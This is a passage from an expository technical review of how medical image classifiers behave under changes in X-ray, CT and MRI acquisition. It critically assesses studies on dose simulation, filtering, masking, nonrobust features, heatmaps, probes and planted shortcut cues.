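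Sensitivity to small pixel changes is also the wrong measure of stability under changes in acquisition. When the X-ray tube moves closer, pixels at the edge of the heart change from dark lung to bright heart. This change far exceeds the limits used in adversarial attacks, yet a radiologist sees the same chest. A guarantee that the score is stable under every tiny pixel change therefore doesn't cover a change of distance. A network that fails under attack may still be stable when the hospital buys a new detector.

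### Settings that change together

Acquisition settings usually change together. For example, a bedside image combines a different position, a shorter tube distance and a different exposure. Such images are common. In *MIMIC-CXR*, a public collection from a Boston hospital, 60.5% of 230,697 frontal images were bedside AP images, according to *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*.

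Erenstein, Krijnen and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Simulated Dose Reduction on the Performance of Artificial Intelligence*, compared PA and AP images in the same collection. The tube was on average 183 centimetres from the detector for PA images and 165 for AP images. AP images also had a lower tube voltage and a higher exposure, and came from older patients. In a random sample of 100 images of each view, the team saw faults such as rotation, shallow breathing or missing anatomy in 52 AP and 15 PA images. Tubes or wires were visible in 73 AP and 13 PA images.

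Some changes in image acquisition are physically linked. The number of photons reaching a detector falls with the square of its distance from the tube, so moving the tube from 72 inches to 40 more than triples the count unless the technologist reduces the exposure. A simulator that imitates this move by enlarging the heart, without changing the noise and scatter, may produce an image that no machine would.

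Testing settings separately can also miss a failure. Suppose a healthy patient scores 0.3, the threshold is 0.5, and a new position, distance and exposure each raise the score by 0.1. None of them changes the classification alone, but together they raise the score to 0.6. Effects can also multiply. In the example with 1% noise, halving the dose raises the noise to 1.4% and edge enhancement raises it to about 2%, but the two together raise it to 2.8%.

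Testing every combination of acquisition settings soon becomes impractical, since five settings with three levels each give 243 combinations. A tester could instead draw whole combinations from the headers of real images, which would also avoid combinations that no hospital uses. The tester should then apply the same combinations to images of sick and healthy patients, or the test would reproduce the link between bedside imaging and disease.

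Image acquisition can also differ between patient groups. A 2024 paper by Lotter, cited in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026), linked acquisition parameters to networks' ability to recognise a patient's race from a chest X-ray. A difference in a classifier's scores between racial groups could therefore come partly from how the X-rays were taken.

### Chest radiographs at half and a quarter of the dose

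Erenstein and colleagues tested how a lower dose affects chest X-ray classifiers. X-raying each patient at several doses would be unethical, because radiation can cause cancer, so they simulated the lower doses. They imaged a dummy chest at 15 combinations of voltage and exposure and measured how the noise varied with brightness. They then added matching noise to real images, choosing its strength partly by eye, and restored the original range of grey values.

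The team trained 14 networks on MIMIC-CXR, one for each of seven findings at each of two image sizes, 254 by 305 pixels and 127 by 152. Simulated cuts of 50% and 75% changed the AUROC by less than 0.005 on average. The paper gives the largest change as 0.014, but its results include a fall of 0.017, for pneumonia at the larger size. Six of the 28 comparisons were statistically significant, compared with the one or two expected by chance.

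The table shows some AUROCs at the larger size. "Wide mediastinum" means that the heart and the centre of the chest look too broad.

| Finding and view | Original dose | Half dose | Quarter dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, all images | 0.777 | 0.774 | 0.760 |
| Lung lesion, all images | 0.734 | 0.737 | 0.748 |
| Wide mediastinum, all images | 0.849 | 0.844 | 0.837 |
| Wide mediastinum, PA only | 0.779 | 0.747 | 0.717 |
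| Wide mediastinum, AP only | 0.772 | 0.769 | 0.768 |
| Enlarged heart, PA only | 0.859 | 0.853 | 0.841 |
| Enlarged heart, AP only | 0.681 | 0.664 | 0.675 |

Shrinking the images explains much of this stability. The team's measurements of image quality imply that reducing the images to the larger size left only about a seventh of the quarter-dose noise. The networks' input therefore hardly changed, so the results are weak evidence about classifiers that read images at full resolution. Erenstein and colleagues acknowledge that the small image sizes probably limited the effect, though they also suggest that hospitals could lower the dose where networks read the images. The networks' average AUROC was 0.81, so they may have missed fine signs of disease even at the original dose.

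The study measured only AUROC, so it would have missed a uniform rise in scores like the one the Aberdeen software update may have caused. Restoring the grey values also removed any change in brightness, so the study tested only changes in grain.

The average effect is small, but at least one effect is larger. For a wide mediastinum, the AUROC on PA images fell from 0.779 to 0.717 at a quarter of the dose, compared with a fall of only 0.012 across all images. This may be partly luck, because the team made 56 comparisons by view and nine were significant, when about three would be expected by chance. The comparison would still be worth repeating with more images.

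The table also shows a pattern unrelated to dose, a higher AUROC for a wide mediastinum on all images together than on either view alone. Similarly, the pneumonia network of Zech and colleagues did better on two hospitals combined than on either alone. Here, the network could be using the view itself as a cue, or the bedside patients could look sicker. A simulated change of view might distinguish between these explanations, which simulated noise cannot do.

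Erenstein and colleagues conclude that position affects performance more than dose does. The AUROC differed between PA and AP images by 0.087 on average, and by 0.178 for an enlarged heart at the original dose. But while the dose comparison used the same patients twice, the position comparison used different patients. Those imaged in bed were older and had more tubes on their chests, so the 0.087 mixes the effect of position with differences between the patients.

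### A knee with known disease

Alzubaidi and Al-Bayaty used simulated knees instead of real patients. Their simulator draws the ends of the thigh bone and shin bone and the gap between them, then applies attenuation, scatter, blur and noise. They generated 260 knees with no, doubtful or mild arthritis. Each knee appears in a reference image, a low-dose image with the same geometry, and an image with a slightly different beam angle and tube distance.

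Alzubaidi and Al-Bayaty classified the knees using radiomic features, which are numbers that fixed formulas calculate from an image's brightness, shapes and texture. Models trained on reference images did worse on the low-dose and shifted images. Training on all three kinds of image recovered much of the lost performance. The results are reported without AUROC figures, so the size of the effect is unknown. Some of the more complex texture features varied greatly between repeated simulations, especially at low dose, even though the simulated bone was unchanged.

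This design is useful because the disease is known exactly and cannot change between images, but a changed score still doesn't show that a model relied on a non-causal feature. The gap between the bones is magnified on the image by the ratio of the tube-to-detector distance to the tube-to-knee distance, which can range from 1.10 to 1.33 in the simulator. A mildly arthritic gap of 4 millimetres could therefore look 5.3 millimetres wide, while a healthy gap of 4.5 millimetres could look only 5. A model that measured only the gap, a genuine sign of arthritis, would get both knees wrong. The shift in the experiment was small, so the effect there was probably weaker than in this example.

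Nobody has yet compared these images with real radiographs or phantoms. The simulator is two-dimensional and represents soft tissue crudely. Its perfect labels probably make the models look better than they would in a clinic. None of the three protocols combined a low dose with shifted geometry, so the experiment cannot show whether the two together do more harm than either alone.

### Noise, metal and motion in CT

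Highton and colleagues developed one of the earlier systems for testing imaging software without access to its training data. Their method turns a CT slice back into the beam measurements that could have produced it, adds noise to those measurements and reconstructs the slice, which gives the noise a realistic pattern. They could also insert a simulated steel rod into the spine, which causes streaks across the slice, or tilt part of the body as if the patient had moved.

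They modelled the scoring on ROOD-MRI, a 2023 benchmark for programs that outline structures in brain MRI. A corruption benchmark of this kind applies each fault at several levels of severity, then averages the loss of performance:

degradation = Σₛ wₛ (M₀ − Mₛ) / Σₛ wₛ.

M₀ is performance on the original images, Mₛ is performance at severity s, and wₛ is the weight of that severity. ROOD-MRI uses fixed weights of (2/3)ˢ, so mild faults count most. For noise, Highton and colleagues instead based the weights on how often each level occurred in a collection of lung scans. Extreme noise received no weight, so failures at noise levels not seen in practice do not worsen a program's score.

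The tested programs outlined livers or located lung nodules rather than classifying whole images, but the results are still a warning for classifiers. One network reached an overlap with the experts' outlines of 0.81 (1 is perfect) and lost 0.12 under noise. The same design with its input restricted to the brightness range of the liver reached 0.91 but lost 0.22. Restricting the input improved performance on clean images but made the network less stable, probably because noise pushed many pixels outside the range it had learned. A program for finding nodules lost only 0.001 under noise but 0.23 with a metal rod, so stability under one kind of fault does not predict stability under another.

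In *Image-Domain Poisson-Perturbation Robustness of Ischemic Core/Penumbra—Bearing NCCT Slice Classification*, Ghosal, Ghosal and Lou (2026) used a simpler method, adding noise to finished CT slices of the brain. They replaced each brightness I, on a scale from 0 to 1, with Poisson(λI)/λ and tried values of λ from 1 to 40. The task was to flag slices showing stroke damage in a test set of 809 slices from 10 patients.

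These settings add a lot of noise. For a mid-grey pixel, the noise is about 22% even at λ = 40, and at λ = 1 every pixel ends up black or white. An existing classifier still had an AUROC of 0.83 at λ = 1 and between 0.92 and 0.94 at the other settings, so it must have relied on broad patterns of light and dark. Those patterns were not necessarily stroke damage, because every patient had had a stroke and the healthy slices came from other levels of the same heads. A network could therefore do well by recognising the levels where damage is common.

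At a threshold of 0.5, the same classifier found at most 12.8% of the damaged slices, and at two of the five noise settings it found none. The threshold seems to have been useless despite good ranking, but the noise was probably not the cause. On a second collection of 52 patients, the classifier called every slice healthy even without added noise. Its training images are unknown, and the threshold may never have suited these scanners. AUROC on the second collection was 0.47 on clean slices and rose to between 0.64 and 0.75 with noise. Ghosal and colleagues rightly warn against concluding that noise helps. A more likely explanation is that the noisy slices happened to look more like the classifier's training images.

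New networks trained on slices with all five noise levels had an average AUROC between 0.92 and 0.93 at every level. At a threshold of 0.5, they found about two thirds of the damaged slices, with a specificity of 93% to 95%. Denoising the images for the old classifier was less successful, and at λ = 10 a denoising network reduced the AUROC from 0.94 to 0.69. Noise reduction is a processing step, so turning it on changes the acquisition even if the images look better.

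### Scanning the same fruit again

Physical phantoms avoid the need to guess how a scanner works. *Machine Learning based Analysis for Radiomics Features Robustness in Real-World Deployment Scenarios* (Khan, Bernatz and colleagues, 2025) analysed MRI scans of a phantom made of four kiwis, four limes, four apples and four onions. The phantom was scanned with five sequences, or timings of the radio pulses, and scanned again after complete repositioning and after a quarter turn. Two people separately outlined each item.

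The team trained models to name the fruit from radiomic features. When training and test scans used the same sequence, models using eight features that are stable across sequences averaged an F1-score of 0.98 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). When the sequences differed, these models stayed above 0.86, while models using all 107 features fell to 0.29. Random guessing among four equally common fruits would give about 0.25. Repositioning alone did little harm in the repeat scans, which makes this result more convincing.

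Two aspects of the design inflate the figures. The same 16 objects appeared in both training and test scans, so a model could have learned to recognise a particular apple instead of apples in general. Earlier work had also selected the eight stable features using all five sequences, including those later held back for testing.

A later account with the same design, *Robustness of radiomics-based machine learning to real-world MRI distribution shifts* (2026), corrects the first problem by keeping whole groups of fruit out of training. The three sets of features then performed about equally well within a sequence, but the stable features still performed substantially better across sequences. Calibration worsened more than accuracy did. The calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, reached 0.4 when the sequence and the outlining changed together.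 With that error, predictions made with 90% confidence might be right only half the time. The paper treats these findings as hypotheses for clinical studies, since 16 objects are a very small sample.

Swapping MRI sequences is a much larger change than updating a scanner's software. Each sequence is sensitive to different physical properties, so a feature that is unstable across sequences may have measured something real about the fruit phantom that the new sequence doesn't show. The phantom also contains no disease, so scanning it can't show whether a faint tumour would stay visible.

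Repeated images of actual patients would answer that question better. Cai and colleagues came close by using two versions of ultrasound software, but their models did not use image pixels. Fujikawa and colleagues reprocessed the same radiographs, but only radiologists judged the results. A strong test would combine the two ideas by processing the same raw exposure with the old and the new software, running the classifier on both versions, and asking radiologists who don't know which is which whether the disease is equally visible. Patients would receive no extra radiation, but the hospital would have to keep its raw images.

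## Filtering and masking tests: does the model read anatomy or fine texture?

Researchers can rarely scan a patient twice just to test a classifier, so many alter the existing image instead. They remove part of it, such as the fine detail or the whole lung, and measure how well the classifier still performs.

| Test | What stays in the image | If performance holds | If performance collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
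| Low-pass filter | Outlines and broad shading | Fine detail was not needed | The classifier used fine detail from tissue, detector or software |
| High-pass filter | Edges and grain | Broad anatomy was not needed | The classifier used large shapes or overall brightness |
| Patch shuffling | Texture and small structures, in the wrong places | The layout of the body was not needed | The classifier used layout or large outlines |
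| Organ blacked out | Everything around the organ | The surroundings predict the label | The evidence was in the organ |
| Only the organ kept | The organ | The organ contains enough evidence | The classifier used the surroundings |

Any image X is a sum of waves of light and dark. Waves that repeat a few times across the image make up the broad shapes, and waves that repeat hundreds of times make up the grain. A low-pass filter L keeps the waves that repeat less often than a chosen cut-off, and a high-pass filter H keeps the rest, so X = L(X) + H(X). On a radiograph 40 centimetres wide, a cut-off of 50 repeats separates patterns wider than 8 millimetres from finer ones.

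Patch shuffling cuts the image into a grid of squares and rearranges them at random. This breaks up the outline of the heart, so the classifier can't measure the heart's width, but the mesh pattern of scarred lung remains visible within each square. A small nodule remains visible too, so a classifier that still works after shuffling does not necessarily rely on texture.

All these tests come in two versions. Running a trained classifier on altered images measures what that classifier uses, but the altered images are unlike any it trained on. Training a new classifier on altered images avoids this problem, but it only shows what information the images still contain, which the original classifier may have ignored.

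### Texture bias in networks trained on photographs

The claim that networks rely more on texture than on shape comes from Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They studied convolutional networks, which build up their output from small patterns detected across the image. They used software to repaint one object with the surface of another, such as a boat with the texture of chairs. People mostly identified the image by its shape, while the networks mostly classified it by its texture. The study collected about 49,000 answers from 97 people.

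Stylized-ImageNet is a training set that keeps the shapes in its images but replaces the original textures with random ones. According to *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025), networks trained on it relied more on shape and coped better with degraded images.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, criticise this experiment. The borrowed texture covered the background as well as the object, so it took up more of the picture than the shape. It also included pieces of outline. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape.

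Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time from 800 photographs and tested 20 people and a range of networks. The table shows the share of the original accuracy that remained after each removal. ResNet50 is a standard convolutional network, and CLIP is a network trained on captioned pictures.

| | Shuffled, 3 × 3 grid | Shuffled, 6 × 6 grid | Fine detail smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
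| People | 97% | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% |

The team concludes that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel, and not on texture. However, the treatments differed in strength. By the team's own measures, smoothing left about half of the texture, while the finer shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape, so it is safer to compare people with networks under the same treatment. With smoothing, people lost 2% of their accuracy and the basic ResNet50 lost 20%, so that network depended more on fine detail than people do. Better training reduced the difference.

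Results from everyday photographs also don't carry over directly to medicine. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet50 networks on five sets of medical images. Smoothing did moderate harm on tissue slides and blood cells but very little on skin lesions and photographs of the retina. Removing colour did the most harm, except on chest X-rays, which have none. They also cite a warning from skin-lesion research that pushing networks to rely on shape may be counterproductive in medicine.

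### Patient race in heavily filtered X-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, which radiologists generally believe is almost impossible. The AUROC was still at least 0.91 on chest X-rays from hospitals outside the training data.

The team then trained new networks on filtered X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, the Boston collection. The filter's diameter sets the cutoff between coarse and fine patterns. Performance stayed high with a low-pass filter, which keeps the coarse patterns, until the diameter shrank to about 10. With a high-pass filter, which keeps the fine ones, it stayed high up to a diameter of about 100. If the diameter has its usual meaning, then at these limits the low-pass images of a 40-centimetre radiograph contained only patterns at least 8 centimetres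 wide, and the high-pass images only patterns finer than 8 millimetres. The radiologists on the team could not recognise the most heavily high-pass filtered images as X-rays.

The networks could recognise race from either the fine texture left by a high-pass filter or the anatomy left by a low-pass filter, so running only one of these tests could have led someone to conclude that they relied on only one kind of detail. The information was also spread across the image. In most cases a single ninth of the image gave almost the same performance as the whole, and removing any one ninth made little difference. Networks did better with the lungs removed than with only the lungs, and best with the complete image.

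Differences in image acquisition could reveal a patient's race to a model. Gichoya and colleagues found that models still predicted race well when all the images came from one kind of equipment or one hospital, so differences between machines are unlikely to explain most of their performance. Exposure and positioning can still vary on one machine and may contribute. Predicting race from age, sex, disease and body size together gave an AUROC of only about 0.65.

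Gichoya and colleagues write that models appear to use their ability to recognise race in ways that produce different health outcomes. Their experiments do not test this, because the networks were trained to predict race, not disease. The experiments do show that an image can be unrecognisable to a radiologist and still contain a strong cue, so filtering does not reliably remove such cues.

### Cropping to the lungs and blacking them out

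Cropping an X-ray to the lungs removes the letters and markers near its edges. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) used software to find the lungs and cut out a rectangle around them before training networks to tell COVID-19 from other pneumonia.

| Source of training images: COVID-19 / other pneumonia | AUROC on new images from the same sources | AUROC on other sources |
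|---|---|---|
| Hannover, Germany / US National Institutes of Health | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Valencia region, Spain / Valencia region, Spain | 0.96 | 0.63 |

The first network did worse than chance on other sources, which suggests that it relied on a cue whose link to the label was reversed there, as with the bedside scanner in the earlier worked example once hospitals reversed its use. Cropping does not change the contrast curve, sharpness or grain inside the rectangle, and any of these could identify the source.

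The second network did better on outside images, possibly because the images in its two classes came from the same regional health service and were prepared the same way. The experiment compared image sources rather than cropped and uncropped images, so it doesn't show how much cropping helped. For each COVID-19 patient, the team chose the X-ray from the most severe stage, which may have made the disease easier to recognise on familiar sources but cannot explain a result below chance on unfamiliar ones.

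Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, ran masking tests on 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest. They removed either the lungs or everything else, cutting along the outline of the lungs or along a rectangle around them. A network trained on complete images to detect effusion had an AUROC of 0.86 when the lungs were cut out along their outline, and 0.47 when only the lungs were left.

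The network may not have ignored the lungs, because the position of the fluid could also explain these two figures. Effusion collects between the lung and the chest wall, so cutting along the outline of the lung may leave the fluid in the image without lungs and remove it from the image with only lungs. When the team kept the whole rectangle, which includes the edges of the lungs and much of the heart, the AUROC was 0.91. Sourget and colleagues also suspect that the network used something close to the lungs.

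Blacking out the whole rectangle is a stricter test, since it leaves little but the shoulders, neck, upper abdomen and image borders. Networks trained and tested on such images still had an AUROC of at least 0.85 for effusion and 0.74 for pneumonia. The remaining parts can show which view was taken and so, indirectly, how ill the patient was. The black rectangle also carries information, because software fits it to the lungs, and a shallow breath or a large effusion can make them look smaller.

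Sourget and colleagues found a leak of this kind in photographs of the eye. Doctors diagnose glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, partly from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. On 1,345 photographs from three cameras, networks reached an AUROC of 0.78 with only the disc visible and 0.58 with the disc removed along its outline, as expected if they relied on the disc. The team then enlarged the masks for only one of the two diagnoses. Even the smallest enlargement raised the AUROC of the network trained on discs to 1.0, so the network responded strongly to the size of the visible area. Disc size alone is not a sign of glaucoma, so a classifier can pass a masking test and still use a shortcut inside the organ.

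The outline of a mask can also preserve a real sign of disease. Earlier researchers had covered skin lesions with rectangles, and their networks could still classify the images. Trivedi, Muppalla and Pathak (2020), in *Improving Lesion Detection by exploring bias on Skin Lesion dataset*, used masks that kept the lesion's shape, which doctors use in diagnosis. Networks did no better with the shape than with images that had no clinically meaningful information, so they seem to have found other cues in the pictures.

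On ChestX-ray14, the networks that Sourget and colleagues trained on images with the lungs removed reached AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.63. This is consistent with reliance on cues specific to PadChest, but the test images were complete, unlike those used to train these networks. The networks trained on complete images also did poorly on ChestX-ray14, with AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.72.

### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

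Filters remove detail that a person can describe. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) looked for faint patterns that help a network but mean nothing to people. They call a feature nonrobust if a tiny, deliberately chosen change to the pixels can make it indicate a different diagnosis. They used a method from research on photographs to test whether such features are useful on their own.

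1. Train a network normally.
2. For each training image that the network classifies correctly, choose a class at random. Alter the image until the network outputs that class, without changing any pixel by more than 4 steps on a scale of 255.
3. Give the altered image its new class as a label, and train another network on these images.
4. Test the second network on unaltered images with their true labels.

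To a specialist, the images in step 3 look unchanged but wrongly labelled. Only the faint patterns from step 2 match the new labels, so the second network can beat chance only by using them. Its balanced accuracy (the average accuracy over the classes) was 59% on tissue slides, where guessing would give 11%, and 82% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing would give 50%.

Mouton and colleagues also trained networks to resist such tiny changes, which discourages the networks from using nonrobust features. They compared these networks with ordinary ones on clean images and on images with simulated noise, blur, compression and contrast changes.

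| Balanced accuracy | Clean images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, ordinary network | 88.6% | 24.9% |
| Tissue slides, resistant network | 76.1% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans, ordinary network | 82.9% | 27.7% |
| Retinal scans, resistant network | 72.6% | 60.9% |

On these two tasks, giving up the fragile patterns lowered performance by 10 to 12 percentage points on clean images and raised it by 21 to 33 points on altered ones. Mouton and colleagues describe this as a trade-off that each hospital should settle according to the changes it expects. But they did not add blur or noise when training the ordinary networks, and they note that doing so might narrow the gap.

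Chest X-rays were the exception. The resistant network was not the best on altered images, and the network that used only fragile patterns still performed strongly. Ordinary blur or noise therefore does not always destroy the features that an attacker can flip.

Nonrobust features can also be causal, since disease can produce faint patterns. The experiment provides little evidence about detector grain in particular, because the images were only 32 by 32 pixels. At that size, one pixel of a chest X-ray covers about a centimetre, so hairline scars and grain largely disappear. The result is still a reason not to judge a classifier by what people can see, but it needs repeating at full resolution and on real scanners.

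### Heatmaps and probes

A heatmap shows where in the image a model found its evidence, but not what that evidence was. If the lungs are highlighted, the model could be using scarring or detector grain. Ben Ahmed and colleagues tried heatmaps on their COVID-19 networks and found the results inconclusive. Sourget and colleagues note that their method, which hides one region at a time, may also miss a cue spread over the whole image, such as scanner noise.

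Even a heatmap that highlights the wrong place is ambiguous. *Beyond Classification* (Bai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and exchanges information between them. It classified breast ultrasound images reliably, although its highest-scoring patches could lie outside the lump. The team treats this as weak use of the evidence. But a background patch may hold information that the network gathered from the lump, so the test would be more convincing if removing those patches changed the diagnosis.

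*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) replaces the inspection of single heatmaps with a statistical comparison called OSCAR, using reliance on the patient's sex as the test case.

1. Train a network to find the disease on data where the disease is equally common in both sexes, and another to recognise sex. The third network is the one under test.
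2. Make heatmaps from all three for the same test images, divide each map into regions and rank the regions by importance.
3. Take the median rank of each region over all images, which gives one ranking per network.
4. Use linear regression to subtract from the tested network's ranking, and from the sex network's, whatever the balanced network's ranking predicts. Then correlate the remainders.

A high correlation means that the tested network differs from the balanced one in the same parts of the image that matter for recognising sex. Achara and colleagues trained effusion classifiers on 10,000 chest X-rays in which almost all the women had effusion and almost all the men did not. The correlation was about 0.9 for one network design and 0.8 for another, and it fell towards zero as the team added exceptions to the pattern.

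They also trained a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts something from a network's internal numbers. For one network design, the probe recognised sex about equally well whether the network's training data were heavily skewed (AUROC 0.92) or balanced (0.91). But only the network trained on skewed data performed much worse on the patients who did not fit the pattern. This is the best evidence that recognising a scanner or a hospital from a network's internal numbers does not prove that the network uses that information for diagnosis.

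OSCAR requires the tester to name the suspected cue and have balanced data for it. To test for a scanner shortcut, a tester could replace the sex network with one that recognises scanners, but Achara and colleagues did not try this. Grain covers the whole image, so ranking regions might reveal little about it. The map was of limited use even for effusion. When the team reduced the influence of the suspect regions, accuracy in the worst-served group rose from 26% to 30% for one design and fell from 35% to 33% for the other. The method's p-values may also be too small, because they are calculated as if neighbouring regions were independent, although these heatmaps are coarse and smooth.

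In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) used probes to find the depth at which a shortcut appears in a network. They attached 17 probes, from the early layers to the last, to MedCLIP, which was trained on chest X-rays and the text of medical reports. Earlier work with artificial cues had found that noise spread over the image affected the early layers, while a small coloured square affected the late ones. Pedersen and colleagues therefore expected scanner differences to appear in the early layers and chest drains in the late ones.

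For collapsed lung in ChestX-ray14, the probes' confidence (the distance of the score from 0.5) diverged late, from block 13 of 16. Healthy patients with a drain also got more confident scores than those without one. The AUROC was only slightly higher with drains (0.840) than without (0.812). The drain labels for healthy patients came from software, and when the team checked five images labelled as having no drain, three had one.

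For collapsed lung in PadChest, confidence rose early, which Pedersen and colleagues consider consistent with scanner noise, but this is weak evidence. Only 0.4% of the patients had the condition, so a good classifier should give nearly everyone a score close to zero, which counts as high confidence on this measure. The test set had just four positive cases from IDC, one of the two makes of scanner. Many IDC images also have a letter R in the corner, which the classifier could use as a separate cue.

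The AUROCs give a better hint of a scanner shortcut. The final probe scored 0.852 on IDC images and 0.801 on Philips images, but 0.875 on both together. Philips scanners produced 78 of the 82 positive test images but only half of the negatives. Ranking every Philips image above every IDC image would alone give an AUROC of about 0.73, so higher scores for Philips images would raise the combined figure. But the sickest patients may have gone to the Philips machines, and with so few cases, chance could account for some of the difference. For an enlarged heart, where both makes had many positive cases, Pedersen and colleagues found no sign of a scanner shortcut in the confidence curves.

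### When the disease is itself a texture

The main objection to filtering tests is that some diseases, such as scarring of the lung, are themselves textures, so when a classifier fails after smoothing, the smoothing may have removed evidence of the disease rather than a shortcut. Radiomics researchers deliberately measure the unevenness of tissue, so they do not discard all texture. According to *Assessing robustness of radiomic features by image perturbation* (2018), they usually scan patients twice and exclude the features that change between scans.

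Smoothing can weaken scars and grain by the same amount. Suppose a scar is one pixel wide and 10 shades brighter than the lung around it, and the grain has a standard deviation of 10 shades. The tester replaces each block of 4 by 4 pixels with its average. The scar fills 4 of the 16 pixels in a block, so its contrast falls to 2.5 shades. Averaging 16 independent values divides the grain's standard deviation by 4, also to 2.5 shades. A classifier that relied on either one could fail this test, and the drop in AUROC would not show which it had used.

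One control is to show radiologists the same smoothed images. If they miss the disease as often as the classifier does, smoothing probably hid it. If only the classifier fails, it depended on detail that radiologists do not need. That detail might still be a real sign too faint for people to see, or the network might be unfamiliar with smoothed images, which retraining on them would check. Burgert and colleagues' study of photographs offers a good design because each person saw only one version of each picture and so could not remember the answer from a clearer one.

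Sourget and colleagues ran a reader test on masked X-rays, in which a radiology resident with five years' experience looked at 75 images. Those with the lungs removed included 35 cases of disease, and the resident found two. One was an enlarged heart, which is still visible when only the lungs are missing. The networks clearly used information that the resident did not. But they had trained on tens of thousands of masked images, while the resident had practised on ten images, and one reader is too few to represent radiologists in general.

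A more direct control changes the texture only where the disease is absent. A radiologist outlines the lesion with a margin around it, and the tester computes

X′ = M · X + (1 − M) · [L(X) + k · H(X)],

where M is 1 inside the outline and 0 outside. Setting k to 0 removes the fine detail outside the lesion, setting it to 2 doubles it, and setting it to 1 changes nothing. Broad anatomy stays the same everywhere. For a small patch of scarring, the two explanations predict different results.

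| Fine detail removed from | Classifier that uses scarring | Classifier that uses grain across the image |
|---|---|---|
| The whole image | Score falls | Score changes |
| The lesion only | Score falls | Score changes little |
| Everything except the lesion | Score changes little | Score changes |

The tester should soften the edge of the outline, because a sudden change in texture could itself affect the score. Making the same edit around a random area in images of healthy patients would show how large that effect is. Ben Ahmed's team and Sourget's team both removed whole regions, which takes away anatomy, brightness and texture together, rather than altering texture alone.

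The control works less well when disease is widespread. Scarring throughout both lungs leaves no healthy lung to edit, and a shadow outside the main lesion may be a second sign of the same illness. The tester can still edit the shoulders and upper arms, where lung scarring cannot appear. If this edit changes the scarring score more in patients with scarring than in healthy patients, the texture of the disease itself is unlikely to be the cause.

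## Training experiments: planting an acquisition cue and removing it

Altering test images shows what a trained classifier responds to. Researchers can find out why it responds that way by controlling the training images as well. They train two networks on images of the same patients, adding grain mostly to the images of diseased patients for one network and equally often to those of diseased and healthy patients for the other. If only the first network's scores change with the grain, the link between grain and diagnosis in its training images caused the instability.

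Both networks have seen grainy images, and the grain obscures the disease equally for both, so only the pairing of grain with label can explain a difference between them. The result shows only that a network can learn the cue when the link is that strong. Real datasets still need to be checked for such a link.

### Finding contrast and sharpness cues in COVID-19 data

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to check a dataset before anyone trains a disease classifier on it.

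1. Take 46,894 frontal chest X-rays with no abnormal findings from MIMIC-CXR, the Boston collection, and split them at random into two equal halves.
2. Change the contrast of one half and train a network to tell the halves apart. Train another network in the same way on a change in sharpness. The images are all normal and the split is random, so the networks can learn nothing except the change.
3. Run each network on COVID-19 data that should not contain the cue. It should fail to separate patients with COVID-19 from those without, giving an AUROC near 0.5.
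4. Add the cue to all the positive images, then to all the negative ones instead. The AUROC should be close to 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

Step 3 matters because COVID-19 pneumonia whitens parts of the lung, and a network might respond to this as if the contrast had changed. The team used 25,317 images from Henry Ford Health in Detroit, where the positive and negative patients came from the same hospitals in the same months. Across five network designs, the AUROC was 0.49 to 0.56 for sharpness and 0.47 to 0.49 for contrast, compared with 1.00 or 0.00 in every case when the cue was planted.

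Zhang and colleagues then ran these "shortcut detectives" on other collections. The last row of the table compares real X-rays with artificial ones.

| Collection | AUROC from sharpness alone | AUROC from contrast alone |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDx, a public dataset | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| University of Wisconsin | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Valencia region, Spain | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| MIDRC, from many US institutions | 0.45 | 0.53 |
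| Real X-rays and RoentGen's artificial ones | 0.37 | 0.05 |

In COVIDx, networks that had never seen a case of COVID-19 could pick out most of the patients who had it. The disease cannot explain this, because the same networks failed on the three clinical collections. The small departures from 0.5 in those collections mean little, since the network design used for the table had scored 0.56 for sharpness on the Henry Ford images. A score near 0.5 also rules out only these two cues, so the test would probably miss the metal markers that misled DeGrave and colleagues' COVID-19 networks.

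The team also trained two COVID-19 classifiers, one on COVIDx and one on a similar number of Henry Ford images.

| Training data | New images from the same source | Wisconsin | Valencia | MIDRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

A hospital that chose between the two models by internal AUROC would pick the wrong one. The comparison does not prove that contrast and sharpness caused the whole drop, because the two training sets also differ in patients and probably in other cues. A direct test would be to plant COVIDx's contrast difference in the Henry Ford training images and check whether the drop reappears.

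RoentGen is a program that generates chest X-rays from written descriptions. Zhang and colleagues used it to generate 943 images with no findings and mixed them with 1,000 real ones from MIMIC-CXR, the collection used to train RoentGen. They labelled the real images as positive, so the AUROC of 0.05 for contrast is equivalent to 0.95 with the labels reversed, which means the network separated the two groups almost perfectly. The 0.37 for sharpness is equivalent to 0.63.

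The artificial images looked convincing, but using them to add cases of a rare disease would plant a contrast cue. A classifier could learn to label an image as diseased because RoentGen had made it. Adding artificial images to the diseased and healthy groups in equal proportions would avoid this.

### Planted grain, squares and tags

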